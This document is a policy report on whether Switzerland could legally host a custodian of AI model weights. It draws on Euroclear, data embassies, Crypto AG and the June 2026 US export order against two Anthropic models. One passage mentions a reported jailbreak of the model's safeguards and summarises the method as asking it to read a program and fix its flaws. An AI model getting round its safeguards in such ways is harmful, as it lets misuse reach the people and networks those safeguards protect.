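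Another risk was a shortage of cash. The sanctions needed unanimous renewal every six months, so a single veto could have ended them, as could a peace deal. Euroclear would then have owed Russia the money immediately, even though it had already gone to Ukraine. Euroclear also worried that other central banks would withdraw their reserves if they saw it lend out a client's money. It has more than 40 trillion euros of securities in its care, so even a modest loss of confidence would be costly.

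De Wever blocked a decision at a summit in October and set conditions. The other EU states would have to share any loss in full, guarantee that Euroclear had cash whenever it needed to repay, and also use the Russian assets in their own countries. These demands were reasonable, but to meet them, governments already short of money would have to sign guarantees without a fixed limit.

On 12 December the EU removed one of the risks by using an emergency clause in its treaties to ban transfers to the Russian central bank indefinitely, so the block no longer depended on a vote every six months. At a summit on 19 December, EU leaders put the loan plan aside and agreed to borrow 90 billion euros on the markets, backed by the EU's budget, and lend it to Ukraine without interest. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic took on no liability for the borrowing.

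Belgium held out for about three months against the Commission and some of the EU's largest members, and won. By the end, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta had also asked for alternatives, and the American government had its own ideas for the money. The allies could also get what they wanted another way, as Germany had with its Gepard ammunition. A loan funded by borrowing on the markets gave Ukraine the same 90 billion at a cost the EU could afford.

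The victory was also limited for Russia, which has been unable to use the reserves since 2022. The December ban made its position worse, because a single friendly EU government can no longer end the block. EU leaders also reserved the right to use the assets to repay the new loan. That month the Russian central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about 18 trillion roubles, and in early 2026 it challenged the indefinite ban before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg.

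### Consent, liability and currency

Both governments in the hostage escrow still wanted the exchange on the day the host had to act. The United States lost interest in the Qatari account when Hamas attacked Israel, and the account stopped working the same week. The Taliban never accepted the Geneva fund, and Russia never agreed to any custodian for its reserves. Iran lost interest in refilling the Dutch account but went on accepting the awards, so the account kept paying.

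Agreement between the rivals therefore matters a great deal, which is discouraging for an AI custodian. A state would turn to the custodian only after its supplier had changed its mind, and the supplier would then oppose releasing the models. The hostage escrow avoided this problem because the money moved as soon as Algeria certified a fact, without further consent from Washington. In Qatar and Geneva, the money stays where it is when the parties disagree, and a state cut off from its models would find such a deadlock as bad as a refusal.

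Belgium resisted the most of the hosts because it feared liability. It could have owed more than 100 billion euros if it mishandled someone else's property, and it fought for three months to avoid that. Qatar could say that it only ran the accounts, and the Dutch depositary had capped its liability by contract. A host that would owe the depositor a great deal has a reason to resist pressure even without goodwill. But a government that understood this might decline to host anything on such terms.

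However, liability protected Russia's ownership of the money but not its access to it. Belgium feared having to pay Russia back twice, while keeping the money blocked cost it little. A depositor of model weights would be in a similar position if the host could be sued for giving the weights away but not for refusing to run the model.

Currency mattered less than one might expect. The Dutch account held dollars and paid out for decades because the United States wanted it to. The Qatari money was mostly in euros, but the United States could still block it because the banks involved needed an American waiver to handle Iranian funds without risking sanctions themselves. Most of the cash at Euroclear is also in euros, but in that case the EU controlled both the currency and the law the host had to follow.

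Belgium's example is the most encouraging for a Swiss custodian, but Belgium took part in the decision as an EU member, and several of its allies were reluctant to override a fellow member on a matter that could bankrupt it. No one threatened to indict Euroclear or to put a tariff on Belgian exports. Switzerland has no vote in the EU or in Washington.

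## What legal protection can Switzerland offer, and can it be withdrawn?

Belgium could defend Euroclear with its vote in the EU, but Switzerland would have to protect a custodian mainly by law. How strong that protection is depends on what kind of body the custodian is. A private company or foundation gets only the protection of ordinary Swiss law, which lets Swiss officials in with a warrant. An international organisation can get inviolability, which legally bars Swiss officials from entering its premises or seizing its property and archives. A foreign state could get much the same protection for its own server room, called a data embassy, if Switzerland agreed to this in a treaty. The Swiss government can set any of these protections aside, but setting aside a treaty takes longer and has worse consequences for it.

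### A company or foundation

A private custodian in Zurich would be in roughly the same legal position as UBS in 2009. Swiss prosecutors can search its offices and copy its servers if they suspect a crime, although the custodian can demand that they seal the data until a court has ruled. SECO's inspectors can enter to enforce sanctions. Foreign prosecutors must ask the Swiss authorities for help under a treaty, and the Swiss authorities then seize the data for them.

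A foundation would be safer than a company in one respect, because it has no shareholders who could sell it, perhaps to a front for a foreign government. Its board must use its assets for a fixed purpose. But a public supervisor checks the board and can give it binding orders. For a foundation that works internationally, the supervisor is normally a federal office, so the government would have regular influence over the custodian.

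Foreign governments can also reach a private custodian through its suppliers. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction even if the servers are abroad. Kunz (2026) argues in *Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty* that the danger for Swiss public bodies is limited, because an order requires a court, reasonable suspicion and a criminal case, and American investigators are rarely interested in a canton's personnel files. They would be interested in the weights of a leading AI model. The Swiss health office was more cautious than Kunz, and in February 2026 it put out a tender for a data system in which no component may depend technically or legally on a foreign jurisdiction.

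### Articles 271 and 273

Articles 271 and 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code, which came up in the cases of the banks and Marc Rich, would also protect a custodian. Article 271 bans unauthorised official acts for a foreign state. An FBI agent who questioned the custodian's engineers in Geneva without Swiss permission would break it, and a Swiss manager who gathered evidence on the agent's instructions might too. Article 273 bans passing business secrets to foreign companies as well as foreign governments. Each offence carries up to three years in prison, or more in serious cases.

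Swiss courts enforce Article 271. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Swiss asset manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department without a permit. An engineer at a Swiss custodian who sent model weights to a foreign embassy would also risk prison under Article 273.

The government can, however, permit acts that Article 271 would otherwise prohibit. The responsible department grants these permits, and the Federal Council decides politically important cases, as it did for the banks in 2013. Article 273 has no such general permit procedure, but the owner of a secret can usually consent to its release unless a Swiss public interest or the interests of a third party prevent it. If an American developer owned the weights and wanted them back, Article 273 might be little help to the states entitled to use them.

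Federal prosecutors also need the government's authorisation to pursue political offences. In 2007 they wanted to investigate possible breaches of Article 271 in the case of the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had supplied the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan and later worked with the CIA. The Federal Council refused, so a foreign service that had the Swiss government's sympathy would face little risk of prosecution under Article 271.

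### An international organisation

The strongest existing protection is in the Host State Act (Swiss Confederation, *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies*, 2007). Switzerland uses it to grant privileges to organisations in Geneva and elsewhere. Under Article 3, these include the inviolability of premises, property, archives and documents, and immunity from lawsuits and the enforcement of judgments. If a custodian had all of these privileges, the Zurich police could not search its server room and a Swiss court could not order it to hand over a disk.

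A custodian has to qualify first. The Act's English text, which the United Nations (2008) published together with the ordinance that implements it, requires a body to be active in international relations, of international use and not for profit. Its presence must also be of special interest to Switzerland. Beyond that, the protection varies with the type of body:

| Type of custodian | What it could get |
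|---|---|
| Organisation founded by states, or a body set up under a treaty to carry out that treaty | All the privileges in the Act |
| Association whose members are mostly states or public bodies, with a structure like an intergovernmental organisation | Inviolable archives, tax exemptions and free movement of funds, but not inviolable premises |
| Other international body that works closely with states or organisations | Anything from nothing to the full list, by way of exception |
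| International non-governmental organisation | None of the privileges |

A club of AI developers would probably have to apply for special legal protection as an exception, and a charity would get none. States that want full protection for a custodian should therefore found it by treaty.

The Federal Council grants the privileges, normally in a headquarters agreement with the organisation, after consulting the host canton and its neighbours. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026), the organisation's immunity also depends on its statutes and any protocol between its member states. The Federal Council monitors how the organisation uses its privileges and, under Article 31 of the Act, can revoke them or end the agreement if it finds abuse. The Act does not define abuse.

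A government under pressure might call it abuse for the custodian to serve a sanctioned state. That argument would be weak if the founding treaty required the custodian to serve that state, because Article 1 leaves privileges under international law unaffected. It would be stronger if the custodian's privileges came only from a Swiss grant.

Inviolability also does not protect depositors from the organisation itself. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel has had a headquarters agreement since 1987, and no Swiss official can order it to block a customer, but in March 2022 it suspended the Russian central bank from all its services. Central banks own and govern the BIS, and many of their governments had just imposed sanctions on Russia. If most members of a model custodian sided with the supplier, the custodian could likewise cut off a state entitled to the model, without any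 Swiss involvement.

### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

A data embassy protects a state's own data on another state's territory. Estonia runs most of its public services online, borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. At first, its diplomats carried hard drives with copies of vital state data to Estonian embassies, according to ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*. Estonia then chose Luxembourg to host a working backup, partly because Luxembourg's data centres had the highest reliability rating. The data stored there include the land, population and business registers.

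An ordinary embassy is inviolable under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, but it was unclear whether servers in a rented data centre would count as one. Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court, as Laura Kask, who worked on the data embassy project, explained in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore signed a special agreement on 20 June 2017. The Luxembourg Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill to approve the agreement, contains its full text.

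No Luxembourg official, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, may enter the room without Estonia's approval. Under the agreement, Luxembourg may presume approval only in a fire or similar emergency. Everything stored there counts as an Estonian state archive, which Luxembourg may not search or seize, and Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process. Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities and may not censor or restrict communications with it.

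Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg is subject to international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's own. According to the explanatory note to the bill, the data centre is not an embassy in law, and Estonia pays Luxembourg rent for the room. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, was therefore exaggerating when he described the arrangement to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction".

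Estonia also guarded against its own officials being coerced. Allan Allmere, who led the project, said that nobody could delete the copy remotely even with a gun to his head, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of a *Politico* article. Luxembourg also hosts a data embassy for Monaco and, according to Luxembourg's deputy prime minister, Xavier Bettel, for other states that prefer to stay unnamed.

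No government has tested the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg in a serious dispute. The two countries are allies in NATO and the EU, and Luxembourg has no reason to want the Estonian land register. An AI deposit would be a harder case, because powerful states would want the contents.

A data embassy would also suit some AI deposits badly. Estonia owns the data in its embassy, controls the room and is the only user, so the agreement needs no rule about when to release anything. A custodian is needed because the supplier and the user do not trust each other. If Kenya had a data embassy in Geneva, an American developer would be unlikely to deposit its weights there in advance, since Kenyan officials could walk in and copy them. If the room were American, the US government could keep Kenya out. An escrow between the two sides would therefore still need a third body to hold the weights.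 A data embassy suits a state that already lawfully has a model but lacks the electricity, chips or security to run it at home.

### Switzerland's interest in hosting

Switzerland came late to this market. The International Committee of the Red Cross is based in Geneva but put its "delegation for cyberspace" in Luxembourg, apparently because Luxembourg was willing to experiment with data embassies, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss Federal Council has since made "digital host state" one of its three digital priorities for 2026, covering cyber resilience, data centre security and cloud services for the organisations in Geneva. Separately, it asked parliament for 130.4 million francs for its whole host state policy from 2026 to 2029.

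Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 and presented Switzerland as a competitive host for other countries' data embassies because of its neutrality, stability and science. Guest countries could also use Apertus, a Swiss AI model with published weights and training data, and a supercomputer in Lugano. Fasel wanted a common framework, a kind of Vienna Convention for data embassies, so that states would not have to negotiate each agreement from scratch.

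The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, published with the consultancy Bain in May 2026, sets out five areas in which host and guest must build trust: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. It recommends that both sides log any request by the host or a third party to see the data, and that guests be able to use encryption to which no intermediary holds a key and to move their data and programs elsewhere. It also suggests protections for a set period, so that a surge in the host's own demand for computing does not restrict the guests' access. These protections would matter to a state that relied on chips in Switzerland.

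The framework is not binding. It is meant to support treaties between states, and the Forum had planned a year of consultation after the launch, lasting into 2027. It also describes a weaker alternative to a treaty, a host-country law that lets foreign customers keep their data under their home country's law. Bahrain passed such a law in 2018, and Saudi Arabia published a broader draft in April 2025 (ComplexDiscovery, *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, 2026). A host can pass such a law quickly, but it can also repeal it without asking its foreign customers.

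Switzerland would probably need a treaty to protect a foreign state's data centre, because the Host State Act has no category for one. The Act does cover diplomatic missions, so servers inside a foreign embassy in Bern would already be inviolable. Such a treaty may be easier to discuss once the next global AI summit takes place in Geneva in 2027. *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (digitalswitzerland, 2026) promotes the summit as a chance to advertise the country as a digital host. The Swiss government keeps its most highly classified content in federal data centres, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

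### Emergency powers

The constitution gives the Federal Council two emergency powers. Article 184 lets it issue ordinances and individual orders to safeguard the country's interests in foreign relations. Article 185 lets it do the same to counter existing or imminent threats of serious disruption to public order or to internal or external security. The Council can use either power without a prior vote in parliament.

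After disputes over the Tinner files and FINMA's order to UBS, parliament tightened the rules in 2011. An ordinance based on Article 184 can now last at most four years and be extended once. An ordinance based on Article 185 lapses after six months unless the government has sent parliament a bill to replace it. If the government issues an individual order under either article, it must tell a parliamentary body within 24 hours of the decision. Parliament has no veto, and a copy of a model could be abroad by the time it learns of the order.

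The government used both articles in March 2023 to push through UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse without a shareholders' vote. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its bonds under the same emergency rules. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the write-off unlawful, and FINMA decided to appeal. Courts can therefore overturn emergency measures, but this ruling took two and a half years. Bondholders can at least be compensated with money.

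The Tinner case is the nearest precedent for a dangerous computer file. Prosecutors had seized the family's documents, which included designs for nuclear weapons. In November 2007 the Federal Council used both articles to order the documents destroyed, although they were evidence in a criminal case. The public learned of the order in May 2008. Parliament's Control Delegation, which oversees the intelligence services, reported in 2009 that the United States had pressed for the files. The Delegation considered it excessive to destroy the whole collection.

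The Federal Council had a defensible reason, since keeping bomb designs in a prosecutor's archive was risky. But a future government could apply the same reasoning to a powerful AI model. A foreign government that only wanted to cut off the states entitled to the model could present destroying the Swiss copy as a safety measure.

These powers are most dangerous for a private custodian, which no treaty protects. An emergency order against an inviolable international organisation would breach Switzerland's obligations to the organisation and probably to its member states. The government could still enforce such an order, but it would have to break a treaty openly rather than stretch its own law.

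### Changing or ending the treaty

States can also withdraw protection lawfully. Under Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, either side can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice. After that, Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify one, for instance because Estonia is occupied, Luxembourg must protect the data like its own archives until a legal representative appears. Arbitrators settle disputes between the two states, and the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint them if either state refuses to.

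Two years is enough time to move a file, and probably enough to order new machines, if the guest has somewhere else to go. Notice periods are also common in Swiss headquarters agreements. The Host State Act lets the Federal Council conclude these agreements alone, and the Council can normally end them alone too. A depositor would be safer with a treaty that parliament has approved, because the Council then generally needs parliament's consent to withdraw.

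Amending a treaty can be quicker than terminating it. If only Switzerland and the United States signed the custodian's treaty, they could change it within a week, and the entitled states could not stop them. UBS's clients lost their best legal argument through such an amendment in 2010. To prevent this, the entitled states would have to be parties to the treaty, and it would have to require their consent to any amendment.

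Swiss courts might not enforce even an unchanged treaty. In *Schubert* (1973), the Federal Supreme Court held that if parliament knowingly passes a statute that conflicts with a treaty, judges apply the statute. The court has since made exceptions, especially for human rights, but a promise to store AI models would be very unlikely to qualify. Switzerland would still owe the other states compensation under international law, but they would have to seek it through arbitration rather than in Swiss courts.

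| Form of custodian | Who may enter or seize | Who gives it orders | Who can withdraw the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss company or foundation | Swiss officials with a legal basis | Its owners or board, Swiss courts and authorities | Federal Council by permit or emergency order, parliament by statute |
| International organisation with full privileges | Nobody without its consent | Its member states | The organisation by waiver, the Federal Council for abuse or by ending the agreement |
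| Data embassy on the Luxembourg model | Nobody without the guest state's consent, which is presumed in a fire | The guest state | Either state, after 24 months' notice |

### Crypto AG

These rules apply to what governments do openly. Crypto AG, a firm near Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and its Swiss address helped it win their trust. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They arranged for many customers to receive machines with encryption they could break. Iran, Libya and Argentina were among the buyers. The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA kept the firm until 2018.

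Suspicions were public long before then. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He later told the press about his doubts about the firm. The Swiss federal police questioned people about it but found no proof. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story, based on the two services' internal histories.

In its report that November, the Control Delegation found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported weakened machines. The Swiss service later used this knowledge to gather intelligence itself. Its chiefs kept the matter from the Federal Council, which learned of it only in late 2019. The delegation considered the cooperation with the Americans lawful, because Swiss law allowed the service to work with foreign partners, but held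 that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the firm's actions.

The customers lost their secrets without any change in Swiss law, and nobody needed a permit, an emergency order or a new treaty. Some of the officials who should have protected Swiss neutrality benefited. A custodian of AI models could fail in the same way if an intelligence service controlled its staff or equipment. Inviolability might even make this harder to discover, because it would keep Swiss investigators out of the building.

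The comparison with Crypto AG is limited because the company hid its owners and its customers could not easily check the machines, whereas a treaty body's members would be known and could send their own inspectors. But part of the Swiss state knew about the deception for 26 years and told neither the customers nor its own government, which matters to any depositor that relies on Switzerland's word.

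### Proton and the surveillance rules

The most recent doubts come from Proton, a Geneva privacy company whose encrypted email service is used around the world. Like any Swiss firm, it must obey legal orders from the Swiss authorities. In 2021 it recorded the internet address of a French climate activist after they approved a request from France. That same year it won a ruling from the Federal Administrative Court that email services are not telecommunications providers, which spared it the heavier surveillance duties.

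In January 2025 the government proposed ordinances that would have extended such duties to many more online services. They would have required services with more than 5,000 users to be able to identify them, and larger ones to store data about their users' connections for six months. Providers would also have had to remove encryption they had applied themselves, but not encryption between users. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, threatened to leave the country. That July the company launched an AI assistant and put its servers in Germany, as Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025) reported.

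The move was partly a political gesture, since Proton kept its headquarters in Geneva and Swiss authorities can still give it orders. It now has to obey two countries' rules, as would a custodian based in Switzerland with computers in the EU. Still, Proton's business depends on trust, and it judged that Swiss rules had become too unpredictable for its newest servers.

Parties from left to right, business federations and civil society groups rejected the draft ordinances, according to the industry association Swico, citing consultation results published on 12 February 2026. Swico also reported that Parliament then passed a motion requiring the government to rework the ordinances fundamentally, and that officials began planning a second consultation. The protest worked because the firms and their users could lobby in Bern. A foreign state with a model stored in Switzerland would need Swiss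 allies to do the same, since the Federal Council can change most ordinances without a vote.

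## What could a great power demand of a Swiss custodian of AI models?

Swiss law limits what Swiss officials can do to a custodian, but a great power might not need their help. Suppose an American developer agrees to deposit a model in Geneva for Kenya. The US government could forbid the developer to send the weights, or allow one version and block the next. It could also restrict the chips on which the custodian runs the model. Or it could press the Swiss government to deny Kenya access. American export law covers all of these steps except the last, and in June 2026 the United States used it to cut off every foreign user from two AI models within hours.

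### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are essentially one model with different limits, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners because it is unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards to block such work. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

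Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. American law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices, unless they were permanent residents.

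Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. It did this rather than try to sort its users by nationality (Mondaq, 2026). Many customers reach the models through other companies' software, so Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship of people it never deals with. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), an Amazon researcher had found it and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed it on. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the method consisted mainly of asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It said the method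 had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government may also have had another motive, since it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. SRF's *Anthropic* pointed out that OpenAI and Google had models almost as good and faced no such order. The public evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more, so Kenya might lose a model because of a quarrel between an American company and the US government.

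More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Using a custodian would be closer to Röttger's approach than to Rieck's, because it would also rely on an agreement with the supplier.

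Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the company had agreed in return to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the controls.

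The controls had lasted 18 days, which few users would call a disaster, but nobody outside the US government had any say in when they would end. Foreign governments could protest, but Swiss or Kenyan users had no part in the talks. The promise about future models also matters to a custodian, because the US government would probably expect Anthropic to consult it before depositing a new model abroad.

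### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was what American export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from the Commerce Department telling a particular company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. The department relied on a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, a power it had never used before, according to an export control expert cited by Reuters. The department also relied on a rule against military intelligence use by a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

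A more basic question is whether Anthropic exported anything. Foreign customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government's best reply is that customers can "distill" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. With great effort, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An American company sued over the order on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

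These doubts help a foreign customer who wants to use a model remotely, but not a developer who wants to deposit one. Sending a file of weights from California to Geneva is an export in the ordinary sense, and Harvard Law Review concedes that giving a foreigner access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. The US government could therefore block a deposit with a much stronger legal basis than it had in June.

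The United States has no standing rule against such a transfer at present. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer might now be able to send weights to Switzerland without a licence, provided that no other rule applies. But the Commerce Department could still block the transfer by letter. Such letters are confidential, so the custodian might not learn of one until the weights failed to arrive.

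China could block deposits by its own companies as well. Its list of restricted technologies has included some recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to put a closed model in Geneva against its government's wishes.

### Would American controls follow a copy to Switzerland?

American export law applies to goods and technology from the United States wherever they are. The June letter applied this principle to the two models. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the movements it covered included sending a model from one foreign country to another and passing it on within a single foreign country.

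If the custodian in Geneva had already held Fable 5 on 12 June, sending the file to Nairobi would have been a re-export and needed a licence. Giving it to a university in Lausanne to run would have been a transfer within Switzerland, which the letter also named. The letter covered "deemed" re-exports too, so the custodian might have needed permission to let an Indian engineer on its staff handle the weights. Letting Kenyan officials query the model while it stayed in Geneva would have raised the same dispute about remote access as in the United States. The quoted wording did not require anyone to return or delete a copy that stayed where it was.

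In the letter, however, the department told Anthropic to apply for licences. To bind the custodian, the department would probably have to write to it too, or issue a general rule. The custodian could then point out that Swiss law does not oblige it to follow American orders. If it were an international organisation with full privileges, no Swiss court could enforce an American penalty against its property.

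But obeying only Swiss law did not protect the bank Wegelin, which needed an account in the United States. A custodian would need American chips, and the Commerce Department could put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign bodies that break its rules. American companies generally can't sell controlled goods to listed bodies without a licence. The custodian's American staff would also risk prosecution at home. This suggests that a deposit agreement would need a promise from the US government as well as the developer, ideally a licence that covers in advance every release the agreement allows. The government could still revoke the licence, but it would then openly break its promise to the entitled states.

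### When the updates stop

A custodian can release only the versions it has. Anthropic showed the first Mythos model to selected companies in April 2026 and replaced it with Mythos 5 in June, so a custodian that received only the April version would have been a generation behind within about two months. If training costs kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, a new model two years after the last delivery would cost about twelve times as much to train as the one the custodian held. Spending is only a rough guide to ability, and an old model can still translate documents or write ordinary software. But a state that wants a custodian for cyber defence would need something close to the latest version.

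The US government can slow the release of new models without an export order. Shortly after the June order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). OpenAI objected to making this a permanent practice. A custodian is unlikely to be among such partners unless the government wants it there.

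Updates also fix faults. Anthropic supplements Fable 5's own defenses against misuse by monitoring how people use the model, keeping customers' data for 30 days and trying to shut down successful attacks quickly. A developer would probably want the custodian to do the same, and to install better safeguards whenever someone discovers a new jailbreak. If the developer stopped sending those safeguards, the custodian would be running a model with known vulnerabilities. Washington could then call the custodian a danger, even though American policy had caused the problem.

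The monitoring records would be another target. A custodian that ran a model for ten governments and kept their questions for 30 days would have a record of what those governments were working on, including perhaps the flaws in their own networks. That record resembles the bank files of 2009 more closely than the weights do. A great power that already has the model might want the record more than the weights, and it could ask for it quietly in the name of preventing cyberattacks. The custodian could refuse to keep any records, but then the developer would have a good reason not to deposit the model.

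### The chips in Lugano

Switzerland has some computers that could run a deposited model. The largest is Alps, which the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano opened in 2024. It has more than 10,000 Grace Hopper chips from the American company Nvidia. Swiss researchers used it to train the Apertus model. Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecommunications company, has also built its AI service on Nvidia hardware.

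The Alps supercomputer has enough chips for more than 150 installations of the size recommended for Kimi K3, although they are no longer the newest. But researchers and the national weather service already use the machine, and one installation would serve only a limited number of people at once, so a custodian for whole governments would need machines of its own. Switzerland also can't simply offer its own model, Apertus, in place of an American one. Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told SRF that neither Apertus nor the models of the French company Mistral are on the level of those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

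Nvidia would have to supply the new machines, and the US government can stop Nvidia from selling them. Chips already in Switzerland would keep working after a ban, probably for several years, but the custodian would have trouble replacing broken parts, adding capacity for new states or running models designed for newer hardware. Switzerland's arms customers have the same worry about Swiss ammunition and spare parts. The custodian could use Chinese chips, but it would then depend on China instead of the United States, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies about the risks of using certain advanced Huawei chips.

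### Switzerland in the rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited Swiss purchases of advanced chips. Eighteen close partners of the United States could have bought them almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could in practice have bought none. Switzerland, like most countries, was in between and would have faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and specially approved data centres. The Alps supercomputer, whose chips arrived before the rule, has about a fifth of that number.

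Neutrality doesn't seem to explain the choice. Ireland is neutral and was in the favoured group, while Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO, were left out with Switzerland and Austria. The rule never restricted any Swiss purchase, because the Trump administration abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. But it showed that Washington was prepared to treat Switzerland as a less trusted destination than Germany or the Netherlands, and a later administration could do the same. A country that hopes to store American models would have to ask what it must do to join the favoured group.

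### The rules on chips since November 2026

The rule that replaced it is milder for Switzerland. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department thinks smugglers are likely to divert chips to China. Switzerland is on neither list, so a Swiss custodian should ordinarily be able to buy Nvidia chips without a licence. The department can add more countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it has also said it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions as well as blacklisting.

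The lists could still hurt a custodian's beneficiaries. If the custodian sent weights to the Brazilian government, Brazil would generally need American licences to buy the chips to run them. A remote service from Geneva would avoid this problem.

The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. According to The Vanguard USA, that is the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If Kimi K3 ran on 64 such chips, a custodian could run eleven copies for these customers before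 it reached the threshold. It could therefore legally offer them a modest service, but not one large enough to serve a whole country.

The embargoed group contains China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not Kenya. It also contains poor countries such as Haiti and Lebanon, which have no prospect of training leading models themselves and would be natural members of a custodian. The rule refers to companies, so it is unclear whether it covers a Lebanese ministry.

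Several features of the rule would affect a Swiss custodian more than its threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to changes of use, so chips that a Geneva data centre bought years ago for Swiss customers can need a new American authorisation if the centre starts serving embargoed customers. The rule binds foreign operators as well as American sellers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already met the threshold when the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

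Sellers must also ask how the data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If a foreign data centre can't or won't answer, the seller must presume that it serves forbidden customers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A custodian that promised its member states confidentiality would find it hard to buy chips. The rule makes private suppliers do the checking, much as FATCA did for payments to foreign banks.

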